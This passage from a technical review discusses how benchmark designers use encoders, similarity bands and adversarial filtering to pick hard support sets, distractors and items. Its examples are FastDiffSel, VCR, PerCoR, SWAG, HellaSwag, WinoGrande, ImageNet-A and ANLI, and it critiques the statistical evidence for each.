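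Equal scores could also hide a penalty against OpenCLIP if it is the better encoder. On Bongard-HOI, where no encoder was used to select examples, ProtoNet gained 13.0 points from replacing the smaller ImageNet encoder with OpenCLIP. On Bongard-OpenWorld, the same change gained only 2.3 points, from 56.0% to 58.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to their free-form concepts, which are harder than Bongard-HOI's pairs of an action and an object. They may be right, but selecting images that CLIP places badly could also cancel much of CLIP's advantage. Only a version with random queries would separate the two explanations.

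The untrained nearest-mean classifier gives a slightly stronger hint because it uses each encoder's embeddings unchanged, whereas the four learners adjusted their encoders during training. OpenCLIP did worst with this classifier, with 42 right answers against 60 for DINO. We would expect this order if the encoder most closely related to the selecting one loses the most accuracy, but the gap is only about two standard errors. We would need tests designed for the purpose to tell whether selecting encoders generally score lower as a result of the selection.

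### How FastDiffSel finds hard support sets

Basu and colleagues work with tasks with several classes. The support set contains a few labelled images of each class, and a system must assign every query to one of the classes, so the other classes serve as the negatives. Their method, FastDiffSel, keeps the classes and queries fixed and looks for the support images that make a model do badly on those queries.

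The model that does the selecting is a small vision transformer. It was first trained with DINO and then practised few-shot tasks on ImageNet. Write $f(x)$ for its embedding of an image $x$. FastDiffSel then goes through these steps:

1. Draw the classes and a set of queries. All other images of those classes form the pool.
2. Give each image $i$ in the pool a random weight $w_i$.
3. Compute a prototype for each class $j$, which is the weighted mean of its embeddings:

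$$c_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

4. Compute the prototype loss over the queries. With $d$ as the distance between embeddings, a query $q$ of class $y$ adds

$$-\log\frac{e^{-d(f(q),\,c_y)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(f(q),\,c_j)}}$$

which is large when the query is far from its own class's prototype and close to another.

5. Take one step of gradient ascent, which changes all the weights together in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
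6. Project the weights. Within each class, every weight moves towards zero by the same amount and stops if it gets there, until their sizes add up to no more than $k$, the number of support images wanted.
7. Keep the $k$ images with the highest weights in each class.

The chain rule shows which images gain weight in the fifth step. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prototype $c_j$, then

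$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{g_j\cdot\bigl(f(x_i)-c_j\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

FastDiffSel increases an image's weight if moving the class prototype towards that image would make the queries harder to classify. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, that the pool for "cup" has images at 0, 1 and 8 with equal weights, and that a cup query is at 2. The cup prototype is at 3 and the bowl prototype is at −2, so the query is closer to "cup" and is classified correctly. Giving more weight to the image at 8 would move the cup prototype up, away from the query. If the support set includes only one cup image, FastDiffSel picks the one at 8, which becomes the new cup prototype. The query is now 6 away from "cup" and 4 away from "bowl", so the model classifies it as a bowl.

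The projection never reverses the order of two weights, so after a single gradient step it can create ties at zero but can't move one image ahead of another. Basu and colleagues found that taking more than one step made the tasks easier.

An older method by Agarwal and colleagues swaps support images one at a time and keeps the swaps that most worsen the model's performance. The search took 20 to 200 minutes per task. FastDiffSel is at least 20 times faster and finds tasks of similar difficulty. Because both methods use a model's loss on labelled queries, they are closer to adversarial filtering than to similarity selection.

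### What makes these support sets hard

Basu and colleagues collected 2,400 tasks in this way, 200 from each of twelve image collections. Nine of the collections come from Meta-Dataset, a standard few-shot benchmark. On those nine, they tested 13 encoders and found accuracy 20–30% lower than on Meta-Dataset's ordinary tasks.

The difficulty comes largely from a mismatch between the support set and the queries. One of the twelve collections, CURE-OR, records the angle of each photograph. When the queries showed objects only from the front or back, FastDiffSel filled the hard support sets mostly with side views. In a traffic-sign task with 15% accuracy, the support images of one class were almost completely dark, while the queries were not. In an aircraft task with 21% accuracy, one class had planes in the sky in every support image and on the ground in every query image. Basu and colleagues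 also built mismatched tasks by hand, and accuracy was lower on those as well.

Whether this makes a good test depends on the skill being tested. Another of the collections, ORBIT, consists of phone videos that blind people took of their own belongings, and a recogniser that is useful to them has to learn from blurred or badly framed examples. But a benchmark meant to test fine distinctions between classes should not be hard because of bad lighting. Some tasks may also be unanswerable, since people may not be able to identify a traffic sign in a nearly black photograph. The paper gives no human scores for these tasks.

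In one experiment, Basu and colleagues grouped five-class tasks by how close the classes are in meaning, then replaced the ordinary support sets with ones from FastDiffSel. A designer can use the results to compare the effect of harder negatives with that of harder support sets. Chance accuracy on these tasks is 20%.

| Support set | Most distant classes | Closest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7% | 42.0% |
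| Chosen by FastDiffSel | 33.1% | 24.3% |

Choosing similar classes lowered accuracy by about 21 points, and choosing hard support images lowered it by about 30. With both, accuracy was barely above chance, which leaves little room to tell weak systems apart. The network used to choose the support images was apparently also the one tested, so accuracy would probably drop less for other systems.

### Whether models unrelated to DINO fell less

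If FastDiffSel mainly exploits the weaknesses of its own DINO-based model, models trained differently should lose less accuracy on the tasks it selects. The results for CLIP's larger encoder fit that prediction. It ranked sixth on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks but first on the hard ones when Basu and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder on the support set. They suggest that training on images with captions may make a model more robust.

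A model can do worse on the hard examples even if its training method differs from the selecting model's. One vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, without DINO, still lost about 20% when it classified by prototypes and about 30% when fine-tuned. However, it shares ImageNet with the selecting model, whereas CLIP learned from captioned web photographs. The paper shows most models' drops only in charts, so we can't precisely compare relatives of DINO with the other models.

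Basu and colleagues also selected tasks with other encoders. Averaged over ten collections, accuracy was 38.7% on tasks selected with the original DINO model and 41.1% on tasks selected with CLIP. A larger DINO model and two models trained on ImageNet labels fell in between. They do not state which model they tested on these tasks. If they tested each selector on its own tasks, then CLIP does almost as badly as DINO when the tasks are chosen to be hard for it, and its good result on the benchmark is partly due to DINO having selected the tasks. If they tested the original DINO model on all of them, then the tasks CLIP selects are nearly as hard for DINO as its own, and the choice of selector matters little. Testing CLIP and DINO on each other's tasks as well as their own would show which is the case. Without that test, CLIP's first place is weak evidence that captions make a model more robust.

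## Choosing wrong options for multiple-choice and retrieval tests

A multiple-choice question usually has no support set, so each wrong option only has to be wrong for that question and plausible enough that a system that doesn't fully understand the question might choose it. A designer who uses an encoder to find such options must decide what they should resemble, whether to compare texts or images, which pool to search, and how close an option may be to the right answer.

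### What the wrong options should resemble

One way to choose wrong options is to reward closeness to the question and penalise closeness to the right answer, because an option too close to the right answer may also be right. Suppose a photograph shows a woman with an umbrella, the question is why she is holding it, and the right answer is "It is raining". The option "She wants shade from the sun" suits the question but differs in meaning from the right answer. "There is a downpour outside" is closer to the right answer, but it can't be used as a wrong option because it is also right.

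Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, took this approach for Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a test of 290,000 questions about film stills. Their method, adversarial matching, takes the wrong options for each question from the right answers to other questions. (Despite the name, it does not keep or drop items according to whether a model gets them right.) The weight for giving question $i$ the answer to question $j$ is

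$$W_{i,j}=\log P_{rel}(q_i,r_j)+\lambda\log\bigl(1-P_{sim}(r_i,r_j)\bigr)$$

$P_{rel}$ is the probability that answer $r_j$ belongs with question $q_i$. The researchers estimate it with BERT, a language model they trained to tell a question's real answer from a random one. $P_{sim}$ is the probability that $r_j$ means the same as the right answer $r_i$. A second model estimates how likely each answer is to follow from the other, and the researchers use the higher estimate as $P_{sim}$.

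The balance parameter λ is easier to understand without the logarithms. The weight then becomes a score, $P_{rel}\times(1-P_{sim})^{\lambda}$. Here it is for the umbrella question, with invented probabilities:

| Candidate | $P_{rel}$ | $P_{sim}$ | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a downpour outside | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| She wants shade from the sun | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
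| He is getting out of the car | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With λ at 0.1, the downpour is chosen and the question has two right answers. With λ at 0.5, the sun is chosen instead. Raising λ shifts the choice from options most likely to fool a model towards options that are clearly wrong, which makes the test easier for both people and models.

Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers answer 100 questions at each of several values of λ and chose 0.1, where the workers scored about 90%. This penalty is mild, since a candidate that is 95% likely to mean the same as the right answer keeps 74% of its relevance. For VCR's second task, choosing the reason why an answer is right, λ is 0.01. The same candidate would then keep 97%, so the penalty mainly affects the choice between candidates of nearly equal relevance. People still scored 91% on answers and 93% on reasons in the finished test, although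 these scores are based on majority votes of five workers, which hide individual mistakes.

*TutorCaseBench*, a test of how AI tutors respond to difficult behaviour by students, penalises similarity much more heavily. To find wrong actions for a tutor to take, *TutorCaseBench* (2026) scores actions from other cases by

$$\text{context similarity}\times(1-\text{behaviour similarity})\times(1-\text{action similarity})$$

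where the last term uses the most similar of the right actions. An action with a similarity of 0.95 to a right one keeps only 5% of its score. Even so, embeddings miss some paraphrases, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picks the final three wrong options from the ten highest scorers.

### Rewarding closeness to the right answer

Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, built a Persian test of 106,000 items. Each item starts a sentence, breaks off after a conjunction and offers four endings. The wrong endings are right endings from other items, as in VCR, but the selection method, DRESS-AF, can reward closeness to the right ending. The score of ending $j$ as a wrong option for item $i$ is

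$$s_j^i=\alpha\cos(x_i,y_j)+\beta\cos(y_i,y_j)+(1-\alpha-\beta)\cos(z_i,y_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the item's beginning, $y_i$ that of its right ending, $z_i$ that of the two joined together, and $y_j$ that of the candidate.

Suppose an item begins "The dogs ran into the sea, and then" and its correct ending is "they shook water over everyone on the beach". The cosines below are invented. The last two columns give the score under two settings of the weights α, β and 1 − α − β.

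| Candidate ending | Cosine with beginning | Cosine with right ending | Cosine with both joined | Score (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | Score (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| they came out and splashed everybody | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| they swam after the ball | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| the waiter brought the bill | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

For the first candidate, the first setting gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.79. That setting puts half the weight on the right ending, and the top candidate is close to a paraphrase of it. The second setting favours the beginning, and the ball comes first. (Swimming after a ball is also a perfectly sensible thing for the dogs to do, so neither setting guarantees a wrong option.)

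When all embeddings have length 1, the score is the dot product of the candidate's embedding with a single vector, $\alpha x_i+\beta y_i+(1-\alpha-\beta)z_i$. DRESS-AF is therefore an ordinary nearest-neighbour search around a weighted blend of the beginning and the right ending.

Alikhani and colleagues chose the weights α and β by searching for values that made the test hard for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of 30 trials, they used one pair of values to build a provisional test from development items and measured the model's accuracy on it. The first ten trials used random values. After that, an optimiser proposed values similar to those that had already produced low accuracy. They kept the pair that produced the lowest accuracy, which for PerCoR came from the twentieth trial. For each item in the final test, they ranked all the candidates, removed the right ending and drew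 three wrong ones at random from the next 20.

DRESS-AF combines the two main approaches by using an encoder to pick the options and an adversary model's answers to set the weights on the encoder's similarities. Because false negatives also lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, the search may select weights that let in more of them.

The finished PerCoR seems mostly sound. People scored 89% by majority vote and OpenAI's o3 scored 92%, so items with a plainly wrong key can't be common. But some keys are debatable. In one item, a phone is the first in India with a certain chip and has an exceptional camera, and the text stops at "Nevertheless". The ending marked correct is that the cheaper Pro version has a different chip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the ending that the chip is not the maker's newest and best. Alikhani and colleagues call this incoherent because it moves from the phone to the chip, but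 many readers would accept it.

### Comparing texts or images

Both VCR and PerCoR choose options by comparing texts. This is natural for PerCoR, but VCR's questions are about pictures, and its matching doesn't use them. For example, the option "She wants shade from the sun" is wrong only if the picture shows rain, which a model can't determine from the text alone.

Choosing wrong answers by text matching also leaves clues in the text, because each right answer was written for its own question and the wrong ones were written for other questions. Without the image, BERT got 53.9% of VCR's answers right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers' own model, which saw the image, got 65.1%, so more than half of its advantage over chance was available from the text alone.

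The alternative is to compare each option with the image. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test on satellite and aerial images of military sites. CLIP ranks a fixed list of options by their similarity to the image. The researchers discard the lowest-ranked options because they are too easy to rule out, and the highest-ranked because they may be confused with the right answer. Experts then revise any remaining options that are unsuitable.

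This procedure always keeps the right answer, wherever CLIP ranks it. If CLIP ranks it first, a system can solve the item by picking the option that best matches the image. GroundAttack tries to remove this shortcut by choosing wrong options close to the image. Filtering alone is enough to leave the shortcut in place, though Lai and colleagues argue that the test is more faithful because CLIP only filters options and never decides which is right.

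### Reusing real answers or generating new ones

Wrong options written specifically for a test often differ in style from right answers, whether a person or a model writes them. Using right answers from other questions as the wrong options avoids this. In VCR, each answer is right for one question and wrong for exactly three others, so seeing the answer alone doesn't help a model judge whether it is right.

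To enforce this, Zellers and colleagues find the assignment with the highest total weight in which every answer goes to exactly one other question, then repeat this twice more. A question therefore may not get its highest-scoring candidates. In later rounds, the similarity penalty also covers the wrong options a question already has, which keeps the options varied. DRESS-AF doesn't limit how often an ending is reused, so an ending that is close to many items may appear repeatedly as a wrong option, and a model trained on the test's own training items could learn to avoid it.

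The matching worked as intended. BERT, trained on the answers alone, scored 27.6% on VCR, or 0.03 after adjusting for chance. On four video tests with five options per question, where people wrote the wrong options, it scored 33.8% to 45.8%, or 0.17 to 0.32 after adjustment.

But real answers don't always suit their new question. VCR's answers refer to people by number, so the researchers had to renumber them, which sometimes produced nonsense such as a person kissing themselves. They also grouped answers by pronoun, because otherwise a system could often rule out options by gender alone.

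PerCoR has a similar problem. One item opens with the statement that Earth can support life and that Mars probably also could in the past. One wrong ending is about the design of a computer mouse, and another is about articles published about someone during his lifetime and after his death. The encoder probably chose them because they have the grammatical form of a phrase that could follow "also". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both chose the third wrong ending, which is about water on Mars but doesn't fit the grammar. The item therefore has only one serious wrong option and tests syntax more than common sense.

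A generator can write wrong options for each question. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) does this for medical questions, using a network of linked concepts. An algorithm starts from a concept in the question and repeatedly moves to linked concepts whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the question and right answer combined. It avoids concepts in the right answer, so the path suggests a plausible line of reasoning to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

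Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It in Mind*, use both pools. Their test questions are about where things are relative to a person wearing a camera. They embed each question together with its answer, find the most similar pairs from the same video collection and question type, and use those pairs' answers as candidate wrong options. GPT-4o-mini polishes the wording, and it writes more options if too few candidates pass the checks.

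### Taking the nearest options or skipping them

The nearest candidates are the most tempting, but they are also the most likely to be correct. Designers handle this in very different ways. At one extreme, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, takes its wrong options from the rules least similar to the one being tested. Few of these options should be correct by accident, but many of the items are probably easy.

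Other benchmarks choose wrong options from a similarity band that excludes the nearest candidates. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell what a wearer of smart glasses wants. The wrong options are goals from other recordings, between the 95th and 99th percentile of similarity to the right one. The 3,477 recordings come from 165 scripts, so a script has about 21 recordings on average, all with nearly the same goal. If the percentiles count repeated goals separately, skipping the top 1% removes the nearest 35 or so, which is enough for most scripts. But some scripts have as many as 40 recordings, so a few near-duplicates of the right answer may remain among the wrong options.

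The remaining options are not very close. For "search how to train a dog to sit", the wrong options include searching for how to take care of a tree. People's accuracy was 97% on a version whose options came from the bottom 80% and 93% on this version, while the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. The two versions shared 584 questions, too few to show that the nearer options reduced models' accuracy more than people's.

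Wang and colleagues instead use fixed limits, keeping answers whose cosine similarity to the right one is between 0.25 and 0.92. These limits suit only the encoder they were set for. Percentiles carry over more easily to other encoders, but a percentile band always returns some answers, even if the pool contains nothing close or is full of right answers.

Like any upper limit, 0.92 may remove ideal wrong options, such as "The sink is on your right" when it is on the left. It may also let through a paraphrase of the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore add a model that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. They reject a candidate if this probability is 0.7 or more in either direction between the candidate and the right answer.

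Drawing at random from a larger group also lowers the risk. Suppose one of the three nearest candidates is a false negative. It is certain to enter the test if the designer takes the three nearest. If the designer instead draws three at random, the chance is 30% with the top 10 and 15% with the top 20.

### A direct comparison on HellaSwag

Alikhani and colleagues tried two of these settings on *HellaSwag* (2019), an English sentence-completion test in which a language model wrote the wrong endings. They kept the beginnings and correct endings but replaced the wrong endings with correct endings from other items. They drew three from the top 10 for a harder version, and skipped the top three and drew from the next 20 for an easier one. They tuned α and β separately for each version, again against GPT-4o-mini, and then tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

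| Version | People's accuracy | Fall in the two models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – |
| Easier | 89.5% | 5–7 points |
| Harder | 83% | 14–16 points |

People answered only 200 items from each version. Treating these as separate samples, the standard error of the fall from 90% to 83% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{200}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{200}}=0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the human fall therefore runs from 0.3 to 13.7 points. People probably lost less than the models, but the difference could be very small. On the easier version, the interval runs from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 6.4, so people may have lost about as much as the models did.

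The harder version may also contain more false negatives. If these caused the entire seven-point drop in human scores, they probably lowered the models' scores by a similar amount, which would leave about seven to nine points of the models' drop unexplained.

### Whether the models had been using artefacts

Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had relied partly on artefacts (traces of style in the machine-written endings) that people did not use. The models' larger fall has other possible explanations.

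One possible explanation for the fall in scores is the tuning. GPT-4o-mini was sure to do badly because the search kept the weights that gave it the lowest score. But Gemma's score fell by a similar amount, even though the search didn't target it. The search also adjusted only two numbers, so it had little room to exploit one model's quirks. The tuning therefore probably doesn't account for most of the fall, but Gemma's result doesn't show that artefacts do. Closely related endings may confuse both models more than they confuse people.

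The easier version provides a better test. Both rebuilt versions use only human-written endings, so neither contains the artefacts of the original. Yet the models lost another 7 to 11 points between the easier version and the harder one. Closer endings must have caused that part of the fall, through real difficulty or false negatives. The loss of artefacts can directly explain only the first 5 to 7 points. (It could have had a larger effect if the new endings in the easier version were also easier in other ways, which would have hidden some of the loss.)

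A blind baseline, in which the models see only the endings, would help to settle whether they used artefacts. If they did, they should still pick many right endings in the original, and far fewer in the rebuilt versions. Alikhani and colleagues draw their conclusion without this comparison.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the original HellaSwag with and without the beginning of each item. A smaller Gemma 3 model scored 79.2% with the beginnings and 64.6% without them. Across the ten models in the main study, about 68% of predictions stayed the same when the beginning was removed. The paper also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the items for faults, and it flagged utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of them.

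HellaSwag's wrong endings therefore make it possible to answer many questions without the beginning. But a model that can do this may still use the beginning when it is there, as Srikanth and Rudinger found on a similar test. Artefacts plausibly explain part of the fall, but nobody has measured how much.

### Choosing photographs by their captions

In a retrieval test, the wrong options are other items in the collection, so the designer mainly chooses the space in which to compare items and how far the wrong options should be from the correct one. Dutta and Kanungo chose wrong options by caption similarity, using a text encoder (all-mpnet-base-v2) unconnected with the four systems they tested. Two of those systems compare embeddings of captions and photographs, and the other two are language models.

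| System | Type | Right photograph ranked first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Embedding | 80.4% | 78.0–82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 79.6% | 77.2–82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 78.9% | 76.3–81.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 | Embedding | 67.3% | 64.4–70.3% |

Random ranking would score 4%. Dutta and Kanungo found no significant difference between the top three systems on 1,000 searches, but that doesn't prove they are equally good. Gemini Embedding 2 alone was right on 88 searches and GPT-4.1 alone on 73, so Gemini led by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 4. Nova 2 was clearly worse, possibly because the researchers used its general-purpose setting instead of the one for image retrieval.

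They give two reasons for comparing captions instead of photographs. First, the task is to find a photograph from a caption, so the negatives should be hard to tell apart given the caption. Second, people naturally express the similarity of images in words. The first reason is stronger. Two photographs can look alike because both are dark and blue, but if only one shows a dog, a caption about a dog would still separate them easily.

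The drawback is that photographs with similar captions are the most likely to fit the same caption. Dutta and Kanungo set no upper limit on how similar a negative can be. Their 24 negatives are the most similar of 4,999 candidates, all within the top 0.5%, while Veerabadran and colleagues discard the top 1%. In one of Dutta and Kanungo's examples, the systems that chose wrong photographs still made reasonable choices.

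They argue that this ambiguity affects all four systems equally, because none receives information about which photograph the caption came from. That may keep the ranking fair, but ambiguous items still lower the scores and make real differences harder to see. Checking by hand the 123 searches that both Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 failed would be a quick way to look for captions that fit several photographs.

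Dutta and Kanungo also acknowledge that negatives with similar captions may not look similar, and that results with 25 photographs may not hold when searching a whole collection. Another limitation is that the selection depends on what one annotator mentioned. One person may write "a man on a ladder" and another "a man washing windows" about the same photograph, and the two captions have different neighbours. The collection has five captions for each photograph, so averaging the similarity over all five would make the choice less arbitrary.

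The table below sets out the main gain and risk of each choice.

| Choice | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward closeness to the question, penalise closeness to the right answer | Fewer accidental right answers | The right answer may still suit the question best, so the text gives it away |
| Reward closeness to the right answer | Options that are hard to tell from it | Paraphrases and other right answers |
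| Compare texts | Works without an image encoder, and the negatives are hard to separate by description | Options that also fit the image |
| Compare options with the image | Harder to answer by picking whatever matches the image | Depends on how well one encoder reads images |
| Reuse real answers | Right and wrong options share a style | Options that don't fit the new question's grammar or topic |
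| Generate options | Options that suit the item | Differences in style that reveal the right answer |
| Take the nearest few | The hardest test | The most false negatives |
| Take a band that skips the nearest | Fewer false negatives | Loses some of the best wrong options, and the right answer may stand out as the best match |
| Tune the selection against a model | A harder test without setting the weights by hand | Favours faulty items as well as hard ones, and may suit some models better than others |

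## Adversarial filtering: keeping the items a model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering is the alternative to similarity selection. Researchers test a model, called the adversary, on the items and delete or replace the ones it gets right.

The best-known benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2018 and 2019. Models soon did well on several of them, and the benchmarks' history since release is some of the best evidence about the method.

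### The filtering loop in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering for a test of 113,000 items about what happens next in a video. Each item gives one caption and the start of the next. For example, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the next caption begins "She". The system chooses among four endings. The right ending normally comes from the video's actual next caption (she sets her fingers on the keys), and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

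The researchers chose the wrong endings in a loop:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each item. Nine of them form the item's current set, and the rest stay in a pool.
2. The researchers split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. The classifier scores the endings of the other 20%. A generated ending is easy if it scores below the real one.
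5. In each of these items, the researchers replace two easy endings with endings from the pool that score higher.
6. They make a new random split, train again and continue until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the classifier gives the real ending a score of 0.6 and three generated endings scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The last two are easy because they score below the real ending. The filter can replace the 0.1 ending with one from the pool that scores 0.8, which is higher than the real ending's score.

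Each round uses a new split, so the classifier never scores an item it has just trained on. It can therefore succeed only by using patterns that hold across many items, which are the patterns the loop is meant to remove.

The adversary in SWAG was a set of four small models that relied mainly on style, such as an ending's length, word choice and word predictability. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance during filtering. Crowd workers then checked the items, because a generated ending that the models misclassify may also be a good ending. They rated a third of the generated endings as likely. Zellers and colleagues dropped any generated ending that a worker ranked best or called gibberish.

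The best model at release scored 59.2%. People scored 88%, based on a majority vote of five workers on 100 questions.

### How BERT solved SWAG in two months

SWAG appeared in August 2018. That October, *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, reported a score of about 86% on it, 27.1 points above SWAG's best model.

*HellaSwag*, by mostly the same researchers as SWAG, investigated why. BERT trained and tested on SWAG's endings without the captions before them still scored 74.8%, against 86.7% with the captions. Shuffling the words in each ending but keeping the captions lowered its score by less than 10 points. With no captions and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, still above the best original model. BERT had mainly learned to recognise machine-written text. SWAG's original results had contained a warning, since one model scored about 43% from the endings alone,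 well above the 25% expected from guessing.

A stronger adversary alone would not have prevented this. When the researchers ran the loop on SWAG's generated endings with BERT-Large (the bigger of two versions) as the adversary, its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because the pool didn't contain enough endings that BERT would mistake for real ones. With endings written by GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%.

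HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It also adds how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. On WikiHow, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, because longer endings give GPT more chances to make mistakes. Those mistakes also help people rule out wrong endings, so the researchers compromised on two sentences.

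On the video captions, whose endings are much shorter, BERT's accuracy fell to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Many of the surviving endings could really have happened. The filter could not separate convincing wrong endings from false negatives, because BERT accepted both. Workers then replaced realistic endings over several rounds, and the researchers kept the items on which workers agreed most. This raised people's accuracy on the captions to 94%.

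On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. BERT-Large was still the best model tested, even though the researchers had chosen the endings to fool it. GPT scored 41.7%, and the model that had led on SWAG scored 33.3%.

### How AFLite scores and deletes items

SWAG's method retrains a large model in every round, which takes a lot of compute, and the endings it generates can carry traces of the generator. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *WinoGrande* with AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which only deletes items.

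WinoGrande's items are sentences with a blank and two options. In "The piano would not go through the door because the __ was too wide", the answer is the piano. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs called twins, where changing a word or phrase changes the answer. If "wide" becomes "narrow", the answer is the door.

AFLite works as follows:

1. The researchers train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 items and set those items aside. They use it to embed the other 47,000. These embeddings stay fixed from then on.
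2. They draw 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding whether the first or second option is right. It then predicts the answers to all the remaining items. They do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Each item gets a predictability score, which counts only the classifiers that did not train on it:

$$p_i=\frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

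4. They delete the items with the highest scores, up to 500 at a time, provided the score is at least 0.75.
5. They repeat the last three steps on what is left. The process ends when a pass deletes fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 remain.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. This calculation is far too simple to determine, for example, whether a piano fits through a door.

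Here is the procedure applied to five items, with invented votes and a limit of two deletions per pass. The last item is labeled with the wrong answer.

| Item | Marked answer | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann ate the soup and left the bread because the __ was delicious | soup | 6 of 6 = 1.00 | deleted |
| Tom kept the lamp and sold the chair because the __ was ugly | chair | 4 of 5 = 0.80 | deleted |
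| Mia praised the cook and scolded the waiter because the __ was rude | waiter | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |
| The piano would not go through the door because the __ was too wide | piano | 3 of 6 = 0.50 | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| The jug holds more than the cup because the __ is bigger | cup (an error) | 1 of 5 = 0.20 | 1 of 4 = 0.25 |

In the first three items, a good word goes with the thing someone treated well and a bad word with the other. All three reach 0.75 in the first pass, but the filter deletes only the top two. The new classifiers then have fewer examples of this pattern to learn from, so the waiter item's score drops and the filter keeps it. The second pass deletes nothing, and the process ends.

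The jug also stays, because the classifiers keep giving the true answer, which doesn't match its incorrect label. Filtering raises the share of mislabelled items from one in five to one in three.

On the real data, AFLite left 12,282 items. It removed a sentence about a monkey that loved its balls and ignored its blocks because it found them exciting, which follows the same pattern as the soup example. After training on nearly 41,000 items, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the finished test, while people scored 94.0%. Given only the words from just before the blank to the end of the sentence, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance, so the shortcut no longer worked.

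But the filtering damaged another safeguard, the pairing of questions as twins. A system that ignores the word that differs between twins will give the same answer to both and get exactly one right. AFLite often deletes one twin and keeps the other, which removes this guarantee. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of this family of tests, puts the share at slightly more than half.

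### Filtering photographs and human-written items

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied a stricter filter to photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-A, covers 200 of ImageNet's classes. They downloaded user-labelled photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on them. They deleted an image if either version classified any of ten crops of it correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.

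For dragonflies, this filtering cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often each confusion could appear, so that no one kind of mistake would dominate. This left 1,452 photographs. They picked 80 of these by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one of the classes. The whole benchmark has 7,500 images, and they estimate that people get about 90% right.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. The best model in the paper, DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. It is a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-50, so part of its lead may come from making different mistakes. Yet AlexNet, an older and much weaker network, scored 1.77%, so differing from the adversary was not enough to do well. All these models date from 2021 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence of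 how current models would do.

In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), people write the items that fool the model. Each writer received a passage and was asked for a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The writer kept trying until the model chose the wrong label or the tries ran out. Other people checked the successful attempts, and only confirmed ones entered the test. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. The first round's BERT model scores 0% on that round's test by design. The best model in the paper scored 55.1% over all three rounds, where chance is 33%.

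### Where HellaSwag and WinoGrande stand now

HellaSwag estimated that reaching human accuracy through more computing power alone would take over 100,000 years on a single graphics card, but allowed that better algorithms could change this. The table shows later scores for the three text benchmarks built without human adversaries.

| Benchmark | Adversary | Best model at release | People | Later score |
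|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Four style-based models | 59.2% | 88% | About 86% (BERT, two months later) |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 95.6% | 92% (Qwen 2.5 32B) |
| WinoGrande | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings | 79.1% | 94.0% | 91.2% (UNICORN, by January 2022) |
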